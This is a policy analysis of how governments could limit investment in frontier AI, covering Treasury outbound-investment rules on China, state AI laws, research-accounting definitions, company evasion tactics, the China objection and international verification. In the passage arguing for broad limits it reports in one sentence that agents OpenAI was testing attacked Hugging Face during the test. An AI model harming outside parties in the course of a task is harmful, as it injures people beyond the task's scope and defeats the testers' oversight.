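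The Treasury's definition of "develop" closely follows the one in American export controls. It covers every stage before serial production, including design, prototypes and pilot schemes, so the rule does not distinguish between research and product development. The definition suits manufactured goods better than language models, which a company may keep retraining for as long as it sells them. Running an AI system for customers does not count as developing one, nor does using another company's model, unless the user substantially modifies it.

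Investment in a company does not become notifiable or illegal merely because the company customises another developer's model strictly for its own non-commercial use, provided that the use is not military or otherwise sensitive. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the Treasury had not defined the exact boundaries of internal, non-commercial use. A law meant to slow AI could not safely extend this exception to a developer's own models, because the developer may be using them for its research.

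### Companies instead of dollars

The outbound rule mostly avoids the need to trace how money is spent. An American may not buy a stake in a Chinese company that develops a banned kind of system, even if the company promises to spend the proceeds on offices. This makes sense because an investor who pays for the offices frees the company's other money for chips.

Two partial exceptions apply. An American parent may keep funding a foreign company it controls if the money supports unrestricted work, or restricted work the company was already doing before 2025. An investor in a fund may also rely on a binding promise that the fund will not use its capital for a covered deal.

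A domestic law could follow the same approach only if legislators wanted to stop all investment in the leading developers. If they wanted to exempt customer service or safety research, officials would have to classify the spending inside each company, which the Treasury has largely avoided doing.

Other exceptions narrow the definition of a restricted investment. Americans may still buy publicly traded shares, hold index funds or put up to $2 million into a private fund, as long as they get no more than a minority investor's usual rights. Employees may receive shares as pay, and investors may honour binding commitments made before the rule took effect.

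An exception for trading existing shares would barely weaken a domestic pacing law, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company. But the Treasury's exception depends on where a security trades, not on who receives the money. If Congress copied it, Anthropic could probably keep raising money by issuing new shares. An exception for commitments that predate the law could exempt years of data-centre contracts.

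The rule also makes investors do some of the checking. It applies if they know what the company is doing or could have found out through a reasonable inquiry, and the Treasury treats evasive answers from the company as a warning sign. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the deal, and a wilful violation can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Investors therefore have a strong reason to ask a Chinese start-up how much compute it used, and not to invest if it refuses to answer.

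The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months, or about five a month, according to its 2026 proposal for a new version of the rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*. This number is a poor measure of the rule's effect because it leaves out deals that investors abandoned and any they failed to report.

### The COINS Act and the end of the compute test

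In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, whose provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed regulations to implement the Act. The table compares the current rules with the proposed ones, using the text of the current rules, the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* and Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

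| | Rule in force | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Technologies | Chips and some supercomputers, quantum technology, AI | Adds hypersonic systems and biotechnology, and makes high-performance computing a sector of its own |
| Investment in an AI developer | Ban, notification or neither, depending on purpose and compute | Ban if the company develops any AI system |
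| Which companies count as Chinese | Those with their headquarters, legal home or main management in China, or at least half in Chinese ownership | Adds those that do their main business in China, or whose management a Chinese person can direct |

The proposed ban covers companies that develop any "super intelligence system". According to *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026), this is a new name for AI in general, and the Treasury took it from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29. It does not mean superintelligence in the sense of the draft treaty. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes the change as significantly more restrictive than the current tests. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the technology's rapid progress, which had made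 it impossible to identify the advanced models with a single benchmark.

The flat ban is simpler to apply because an investor no longer has to find out how much compute a company used. But the Treasury still needs a technical definition of AI, and the one in the current rule is already very broad. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, and any product that runs even partly on such a system, so a spam filter would qualify. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal would cover anything that runs on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

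A definition this broad does Americans relatively little harm when it applies to Chinese companies, because Americans lose only the chance to invest in them. In a domestic spending limit, the same definition would cover banks that screen payments for fraud and hospitals that use software to read scans. Legislators would have to exempt most of these organizations, most obviously by setting a minimum amount of compute or spending. Dropping the compute test is therefore a realistic option for the Treasury but a much worse one for a legislature that wants to slow a few frontier developers.

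The proposal would apply only to investments of more than $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026). The COINS Act also directs the Treasury to let people ask in confidence whether the rules prohibit a planned investment, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A domestic regulator could use a similar process for unusual research projects. The public may comment on the proposal until December 7, and the Treasury must issue the final regulations by March 13, 2027. The compute and purpose tests remain in force until then.

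### New capital and a company's own revenue

The outbound rule, like any limit on outside capital, leaves a company free to spend what it earns. A domestic limit would be even weaker if it applied only to capital for certain purposes.

Suppose the $10 billion company gets $7 billion from customers and $3 billion from new shares, and a law forbids it to spend the new capital on capabilities research. The company could comply without changing any projects by saying that the shares paid for buildings, safety research and part of its customer service, and that customers paid for the capabilities research. To restrict that research, legislators would have to limit either how much new capital the company can raise for any purpose or its total spending on capabilities research.

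The Treasury's rule handles payment in kind better. It covers share purchases whatever the buyer gives in exchange, so an American cloud company could not avoid it by paying for a stake in a Chinese developer with compute. A domestic law that defined investment as cash would not cover such deals.

### Parent companies and suppliers

Many AI developers belong to larger companies, so a law must also specify when the parent counts as an AI company. The outbound rule covers a company that has a stake, a board seat or contractual control in businesses that do restricted work if those businesses account for more than half of any one of four measures: its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses.

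Suppose the $10 billion company has a parent whose other businesses earn most of the group's revenue and profit. The AI subsidiary spends $9 billion on operations and $1 billion on buildings. The rest of the group spends $21 billion on operations and $0.8 billion on buildings and equipment. AI then makes up 30 per cent of the group's operating expenses but 56 per cent of its capital spending, so the parent is covered. If the parent spent another $0.3 billion on warehouses, AI's share of capital spending would fall to 48 per cent and the parent would no longer be covered, although its AI work had not changed.

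Companies such as Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising but spend heavily on data centres, so they would probably count as AI companies sooner under a capital-spending test than under a revenue test.

The Treasury lists the supplier activities that concern it, including developing chip-design software, advanced chipmaking equipment and certain powerful chips. Its proposal would add high-bandwidth memory and the optical parts that connect chips in data centres. The proposal leaves out some things AI developers buy, such as electricity.

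A national ceiling on AI investment would also have to avoid counting the same money twice. If a cloud company buys $2 billion of chips and a developer pays it $3 billion to rent them, adding the two payments gives $5 billion, but the rent already includes the cost of the chips. Counting only what the developer pays would solve this, but it would leave out data centres that nobody has rented yet, which may be the investment a government most wants to stop.

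### China's limits on foreign investors

China's rules for foreign investors depend mainly on ownership and control. Its 2024 negative list, which sets out the industries that foreigners may not freely enter, has no entry for AI as such. The list generally limits foreign ownership of value-added telecommunications businesses, which include many online services, to 50 per cent. It also bars foreign investors from online news and publishing. A company that runs a chatbot for the Chinese public may therefore face an ownership limit that does not apply to a company writing AI software for factories.

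Since January 2021, a foreign investor who wants control of a Chinese company has also needed to pass a security review if the company works in a field that affects national security. These fields include important information technology, internet services and other key technologies. An investor with less than half the shares still counts as having control if they can strongly influence the company's decisions.

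American policy restricts investment based on what the Chinese company builds, whereas these Chinese rules restrict it based on who would own or control the company. Neither country's rules limit how much a Chinese developer may spend on AI, and Chinese investors or the state can replace any foreign money the rules keep out. Changing the investors' nationality therefore does little for a government that wants to slow AI everywhere. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is also building up restrictions on outbound deals.

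### Cost and revenue tests in state laws

American state legislators have used financial tests mainly to decide which developers a law should cover. The table shows four versions, each of which combines a financial test with a compute threshold.

| Law or bill | Financial test | Compute test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Training the model cost more than $100 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
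| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, for its stricter duties | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than $100 million of compute costs in total for training frontier models | Generally more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The RAISE Act after amendment | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |

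These tests make it easier to identify who must comply. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* pointed out that a government would have no easy way to list all the companies and universities covered by the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. A government can find out fairly easily which companies have more than $500 million in revenue. Finding out which of their models pass the compute threshold takes more work, but it only has to be done for a short list of companies.

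Revenue is a poor measure of how much research a company does. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would not cover such a company, however good its models became. A test of research spending, such as the $1 billion one in California's SB 27, would eventually cover it.

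Training cost is closer to what a pacing law is meant to measure, but someone has to decide how to calculate it. SB 1047 valued compute at the average market price of renting it when training began, so a company with its own chips could not claim that training had cost it only the electricity. But the market price falls over time. On the H100 figures above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. If chips keep improving at Epoch AI's estimated rate, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about ten months, and a model trained then would not meet the bill's financial test.

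New York's original text also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. This financial test, too, needed a technical definition, in this case of distillation. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, he objected more broadly that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

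These four texts use monetary thresholds to identify companies that must publish safety plans, report incidents or meet similar duties, but none limits how much a developer may spend. Companies would fight much harder over the calculation under a spending law, because a mistake could stop a training run rather than just create some paperwork.

### Research in accounting and tax rules

Accountants and tax officials already have definitions of research spending, and a legislature could adopt one instead of writing its own. American accounting standards define research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as turning knowledge into a new or much better product or process. Routine changes to existing products count as neither. Companies normally report research and development as a single total.

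The federal tax credit for research is narrower. The work must rely on a science such as computer science, aim at a new or better product or process, and use experiments to resolve a real uncertainty. Research outside the United States does not qualify. The definition for ordinary deductions is much broader and includes all software development, so a limit that used it would also cover the development of an AI company's billing system.

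When and how a company pays can matter more than how research is defined. Suppose the company spends all of its $3 billion for training and experiments on compute. It could rent the chips, or it could buy them for the same sum and write off the cost evenly over five years. The next table excludes electricity and repairs.

| Method of counting | First-year research cost if it rents | First-year research cost if it buys |
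|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Company accounts | $3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Federal research credit | $3 billion | Nothing |

Company accounts spread the cost of chips over time because the company could later use them for something else, such as serving customers. The research tax credit covers payments for using someone else's computers but not depreciation on a company's own. Under a cap based on either method, a developer could reduce its reported research spending by buying chips instead of renting them. Valuing a company's own chips at the market rental price, as in SB 1047, would remove most of this advantage.

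These definitions have decades of audits and court cases behind them. But tax officials have learned to look for exaggeration, because companies claiming a tax credit want as much of their work as possible to count as research. A spending cap would give companies the opposite incentive, so officials would have to look for research disguised as something else. The definitions also don't separate capabilities research from safety research. They would put the $10 billion company's research at about $5 billion if it rented its chips.

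### Training a model and serving customers

Training used to look quite different from serving customers. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data, which one model generates to train another.

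Much of this work consists of running a finished or half-finished model, which is called inference. The chips do the same kind of work whether a model is answering a customer, attempting a practice problem or writing an example for its successor. A regulator that saw only chip activity would have trouble telling these uses apart, and would have to know who receives the output and what happens to it afterwards. The Treasury's definition covers systems "trained using" a given amount of compute, but it does not specify whether the compute used to generate synthetic data with another model counts towards the total. California's SB 53 is clearer, and includes the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

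Customers' conversations can also become training data. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a separate category for compute that serves customers but later feeds back into training. In their example of a company that is not slowing down, they count 66 per cent of the compute as capabilities work, made up of 64 per cent for capabilities research and 2 per cent for customer traffic that the company trains on. In their example of a company that is pacing itself, capabilities work takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

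One proposal from the AI Futures Project would make the boundary easier to check. During a temporary pause, the government could require a company to use all its compute for inference, with a minimum amount for outside customers. The government would then need evidence that the customers were real, rather than having to judge the purpose of every experiment. The Institute for Progress similarly suggests moving compute and staff from the riskiest automated research to inference and new applications. The boundary would still be imperfect because an outside customer could use the model for its own AI research.

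### Capabilities and safety research

The boundary between capabilities and safety research is the hardest to draw, because the same work can contribute to both. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its responses. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it later made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Developers can also use better tests of a model's failures to identify which abilities to improve.

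Dean and Larsen start with a broad definition. They count compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms or data, the production and filtering of training data, the training of more capable models, and inference inside the company that supports any of these. They propose sorting the work in four steps:

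1. The company records each job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and, for research jobs, the code and data.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify the jobs, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as non-capabilities work.
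4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would be good at catching large-scale relabelling. Dean and Larsen would choose projects in proportion to the compute they use. If 5 per cent of the compute in the non-capabilities category belonged elsewhere, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one misclassified project about 79 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). If only 1 per cent belonged elsewhere, the chance would be 26 per cent. In the $10 billion company, half of the supposed safety spending would be mislabelled, so a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it. The auditor would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which might be difficult if the experiment really could serve both purposes.

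Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use its non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. That aim is sensible for an auditor but too loose for a law that imposes penalties. Their wording also sets different thresholds. The general definition includes work with any positive effect on capabilities, while the category of non-capabilities research allows minimal side effects, and the category of safety-related inference excludes only work with significant effects.

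Suppose the company spends $600 million of its $1 billion safety research budget on methods that also make its models slightly more useful. Its regulated spending would be $4.6 billion if any effect on capabilities counts, but $4 billion if only significant effects count. The stricter wording makes it harder to label capabilities research as safety research, but it also restricts work that may be essential for safety.

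Dean and Larsen warn that even honest employees might classify projects in the company's favour, because people tend to improve a number that others judge them by. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown under strong pressure, but argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the error could still equal 30 per cent of the capabilities work in their example of a company that is pacing itself. They also want false disclosures to carry legal penalties. Companies could first include the figures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or in filings under a stricter law.

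Their method measures hours of chip use, so a spending limit would also have to include researchers' pay. If a researcher spent the morning on an alignment method and the afternoon making training cheaper, the company would have to split their salary between two categories, probably using a timesheet. The law could prevent some of these disputes by counting all mixed work as capabilities research unless a regulator approved an exception. The $1 billion of relabelled experiments would then count toward the limit until the company justified the new label, but safety researchers would also have to wait for permission.

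## Relocation, evasion and foreign rivals

An investment limit applies only to the companies and payments that its definitions cover. A developer that wants to keep growing will look for a place to do its research, or a way to fund it, that the law does not cover. Moving restricted activity outside a rule's scope in this way is called leakage. Foreign developers may have been outside the law's scope from the start, which is the basis of the most common objection to any American slowdown.

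### How companies could respond

| Response | What it costs the company | Rule that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving research abroad | Delay, new sites, staff who refuse to move | Count worldwide spending by any company with domestic owners or managers |
| Raising money from foreign states or funds | Cheaper shares, outside influence, security reviews | Limit total spending, whatever its source |
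| Splitting into units below the limit | Duplicated work, smaller training runs | Add together units with common owners, managers, models or code |
| Booking research as another expense | Risk of fraud charges, lost tax credits | Check the accounts against payroll, invoices and chip records |
| Renting compute instead of buying it | The supplier's profit margin | Count all compute at its market rental price |

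A law that counted only domestic spending would be easy to avoid, because a company's researchers could stay in California and run their experiments on rented chips in another country. Building abroad would be slower, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years. A better rule would count the company's research spending in every country and still apply if the company reincorporated abroad. American tax law already treats a company that reincorporates abroad as American, generally if its old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new company and it does little business in its new country.

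That rule would not stop researchers from resigning to join a foreign-owned developer. They would lose any unvested shares and have to leave their employer's code and models behind. They would also need chips, and the US government has some power over those even abroad. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A similar condition on exported chips could bar foreign data centres from renting them to any developer that had reached its spending limit. The US government would then have to check who was using the chips, often in countries that profit from renting them out.

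Raising money abroad is easier than relocating. State-backed funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have already bought stakes in American AI developers. Suppose a ban on domestic share sales cuts off $20 billion that a developer needs, and a foreign fund offers to buy the shares at 20 per cent below market value. The developer gives up shares worth $25 billion to raise the $20 billion. Its existing shareholders lose $5 billion, but its research budget stays the same. A spending ceiling would limit that budget wherever the money came from.

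A ceiling is more vulnerable to companies splitting up. If the limit is $5 billion a year and a developer wants to spend $12 billion, it could divide itself into three companies that spend $4 billion each. Most research would continue after the split, since experiments may use 90% of research compute and many of them can run separately. The largest training runs would suffer more, because no single company could pay for one that cost more than $5 billion.

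Lawmakers could require units with the same majority owner to share one limit, but the founders might avoid this by keeping 49 per cent of each unit and controlling it by contract, so the law would also have to apply a single limit to units that shared managers, models or code. Owners can be hidden too, and in March 2025 the U.S. Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report who ultimately owns them.

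A company that books research as another expense faces no penalty until somebody notices. In 2002 internal auditors at the telecommunications company WorldCom found that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital spending. Executives went to prison, but the false entries covered five quarters. At its current rate of growth, Anthropic's compute spending would increase more than fivefold in that time, so an annual audit is probably too slow for this industry.

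A company can also move research off its books. The AI Futures Project warns that a developer could have an outside firm generate training data with the developer's model, then take back the best of it. The firm would appear on paper as a customer. The group suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. A spending law could instead count every purchase of data as research, although the auditor would still have to notice data that came back free of charge.

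If a law limits capital spending or construction but not running costs, developers have a reason to rent compute. At $2 an hour, renting an H100 chip continuously for a year costs $17,520. Buying one in 2025 cost about $31,000, so renting becomes more expensive after about 21 months, excluding electricity and buildings. A developer in a race would willingly pay the extra. American accounting rules already require companies to report long leases much as they report purchases, but leases of a year or less can be exempt, as can many contracts for cloud services. The rental-price method in SB 1047 would remove the advantage of renting.

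Relocation and evasion would weaken a well-written limit without making it useless. Each takes money or time, and the most effective rules apply to the whole company wherever it operates. But such rules do not restrict a developer in Shenzhen with Chinese owners and funding.

### The China objection

The objection to a domestic limit has four steps:

1. The limit slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers continue at their present pace.
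3. The American lead shrinks, and eventually China moves ahead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the dangers that the slowdown would reduce.

President Trump has made a short version of this argument his policy. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". A few days earlier he had dismissed fears of human extinction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also described the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy that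 benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

Trump had not softened his position by November 19, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle it, though IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) noted that he did not identify any new order or bill. Until his term ends in January 2029, a federal investment limit would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

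The first step of the objection is true only of a limit that substantially slows American developers. The taxes now before Congress would delay them by days, so they are unlikely to give China the lead. But a spending freeze would slow American progress to about a quarter of its old pace, if the model by Whitfill and colleagues is right.

### Whether China would keep going

An American investment law would not reduce Chinese spending. Chinese developers are limited more by chips than by money. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the H200 is the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence. It has more memory than the H100 of 2022 but calculates no faster, and Nvidia's newer B200 performs more than twice as many operations per second.

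Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, and that they were "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying this because it makes his government's chip policy look successful. Few orders could mean that Chinese chips are becoming good enough, or that Beijing is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later. In either case, Chinese developers could not quickly expand their computing power if American developers stopped.

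An American limit could ease this shortage a little. If American developers bought fewer chips, manufacturers would look for other buyers and prices would probably fall. Export controls would then matter more than they do now, because they would have to keep those chips from reaching China through smugglers or rented data centres.

Beijing might also choose to slow down, but its first response to the companies' proposals was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*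 (2026).

Amodei's essay gave Beijing grounds for its Cold War reading. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides asking the industry to slow down, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute.

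Chinese officials rejected a slowdown that came with limits on China alone, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to an offer of equal limits. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same summit, he also urged Asia-Pacific economies to use AI to upgrade their industries. These statements are consistent with a government that wants both safer AI and more AI, but officials did not offer to reduce spending in any of them.

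### How long the lead would last

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that American developers were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News reported that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures, but a model can match the frontier on one test and trail it on another. The AI Futures Project also estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. China would then be making four to eight months of progress in twelve, which is one third to two thirds of today's frontier pace. The group expects China to slow down because much of its progress comes from copying American models and using methods that Americans discovered.

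The table shows how long a six-month lead would last if Chinese developers slowed to half of today's frontier pace (middle column) or kept to the full pace (last column). Each time is the lead divided by the difference between the Chinese and American speeds.

| American pace after the limit | Lead lasts if China slows to half pace | Lead lasts if China keeps full pace |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 12 months | 6 months |
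| One quarter of today's | 24 months | 8 months |
| One half | Does not shrink | 12 months |
| Three quarters | Does not shrink | 24 months |

A spending freeze corresponds roughly to the second row. On these assumptions, China could catch up after either two years or only eight months. The calculation is crude because it holds China's pace constant, though Chinese developers would have less to copy as they caught up. It also ignores the chance that AI will soon speed up research in both countries. But it shows that the third step of the objection depends heavily on how much China learns from the United States.

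### The reply, and when it holds

The reply to the objection is that slowing American developers would slow their rivals too. One way rivals learn from American models is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation. Neither account shows how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

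The reply holds only if that dependence is large, and the estimate of a year is the AI Futures Project's untested judgement. It also depends on American developers having few finished improvements waiting for release. A company with a year of unused discoveries when the freeze began could keep releasing better models during it, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them.

An American limit could also fail to slow Chinese companies if it drove researchers to a developer in Europe or the Gulf, because Chinese companies could learn from that developer's models instead of American ones. European governments said in September that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao.

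The middle column of the table also depends on Chinese developers still needing outside help. Once their own models can do much of the work of AI research, copying American models will matter less. If a freeze began after that point, the United States would lose its lead faster than the column shows.

The risk of theft could strengthen the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so if they raced to build a much more capable model, China might steal it soon afterwards. If developers improved their security while they slowed down, the United States might end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most. A spending ceiling could hinder those improvements unless it exempted security, because companies would have to pay for guards and encryption out of the same budget as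 experiments.

The group's fallback is that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. This works much better for limits on using chips for research than for limits on building data centres. If the law changed, a company could switch chips it already owned to research within days, but a country that had stopped building data centres would have to wait about two years for new large ones, which is too long if its lead is six months. A government worried about China should therefore avoid a construction ban unless China accepts one too, or keep enough chips in other uses to restart quickly.

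The fourth step is a judgement about which danger is greater. Amodei partly agrees with Trump. He has written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", yet he still wants to slow down. These positions are compatible if the slowdown is shorter than America's lead. The AI Futures Project thinks an American slowdown without China could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

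### What an international limit would require

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not about spending less on it. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The November round was to cover sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

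If the governments did negotiate an investment limit, they would first have to agree on its size. Suppose that American developers spend $400 billion a year and Chinese ones $100 billion. Beijing would probably refuse to freeze both at those levels, because that would preserve a fourfold American advantage. An equal ceiling of $100 billion would cut American spending by three quarters without reducing Chinese spending, and no American president would be likely to sign such an agreement.

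Equal spending would not buy equal amounts of research. Chinese salaries are generally lower, but export controls force Chinese developers to use weaker chips. If a dollar bought half as much compute in China, Beijing could reasonably ask for a higher spending ceiling or an end to the controls. The treaty would also need a schedule for lowering the ceilings as chips and methods improved.

Government support is harder to count than private spending. A Chinese province might give a developer cheap land and electricity, a state bank might lend to it below the market rate, and the army might pay for research under a secret budget. American defence and intelligence agencies have secret budgets too. The agreement would have to put a value on all this support. It would also have to cover other countries with enough money to host a displaced developer.

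An investment limit would be harder to reverse quickly than an agreement that only restricts what existing chips may do. Under the latter, countries could keep building data centres for permitted uses, then turn all that compute to research at once if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project fears that capabilities would then advance extremely fast. To deter this, it has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's compute. If an investment limit had kept the data centres from being built, a government that broke the agreement would have plenty of money but would still need time to turn it into computing power.

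### Verifying money and verifying machines

Arms control offers a discouraging precedent for limiting budgets. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military spending by 10 per cent. The proposal failed, partly because governments could not agree on how to measure and compare their spending. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev disclosed that Soviet defence spending was 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the published figure. The superpowers had, however, limited missile launchers since 1972, because they could count silos and submarines by satellite.

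Large data centres are easier to detect than spending, because a gigawatt-scale site is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city. Smaller sites are easier to hide, however, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or train a new model. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks an international agreement would need equipment inside data centres, such as devices that monitor the traffic between machines. Financial accounts reveal little more about how chips are used, but they can show the total cost of a programme spread over many small sites.

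Those accounts are easiest to check when a company needs foreign investors. For more than a decade China refused to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove such companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 the inspectors reported full access for the first time. The same threat would have little effect on a developer that relied on Chinese state funding.

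Money may be as easy to verify as chips for private companies, but it is considerably harder to verify for governments. Inspectors would do best to compare the two. If a country declared $20 billion of chip purchases but its foreign suppliers recorded sales of $30 billion, inspectors would know to look for the missing chips. This check depends on the buyer and seller answering to different governments, so it would become less useful as China replaced foreign chips with its own.

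## Arguments for and against broad limits

Even if a government could enforce a limit on AI investment, and foreign rivals did not make it pointless, the government would have to decide whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A broad limit applies to all of a developer's AI spending, or to all of its research, regardless of each project's purpose. This breadth is the main attraction, but it also prompts most of the objections.

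### The case for a broad limit

Company promises are fragile because each company fears that the others won't slow down. A law that binds every large developer at once removes most of that fear, and companies may resist it less than one would expect. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

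Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points of risk, which is probably more than winning is worth. If companies face similar incentives, a law would mainly have to assure each company that the others will hold back, and companies would have less reason to evade it. Carlsmith admits that the argument fails for anyone who doesn't believe in the danger. A company that doesn't believe in it would race anyway, so the law would still need penalties.

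A limit on total spending also requires less trust in companies than a rule about safety. The regulator must check a company's accounts, but does not have to accept the company's description of what its models can do.

The limit also takes effect before a dangerous model exists. Tests come after at least some of the training, and a model can do harm during them. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face during the test. Tests also tend to find the dangers their designers thought of, while slower development also delays the unexpected ones.

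A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related argument for regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. It argues that rules about particular models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. A spending limit would be one way to regulate a company as a whole, but the argument supports any rule that applies to the developer, including rules that do not limit its spending.

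The simplest objection to broad limits is that nobody has shown enough harm to justify them. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad (2026) responds to "We Must Act Now", an open letter whose signatories included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen. Basharzad points out that the letter's predictions about jobs and growth are all qualified with "could", and wants governments to wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm. That standard is reasonable for job losses, which a government can measure and partly repair, but poor for a disaster that nobody can undo, because the evidence would arrive too late.

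### Useful products and medical research

A limit on all AI investment would cut spending on AI for drug discovery as well as on self-improving AI. The best reply is that hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for existing models, and that many scientific tools cost far less to build than a frontier model. The loss would be whatever better general models might have contributed, which could be large if AI is about to do much of the work of medical research.

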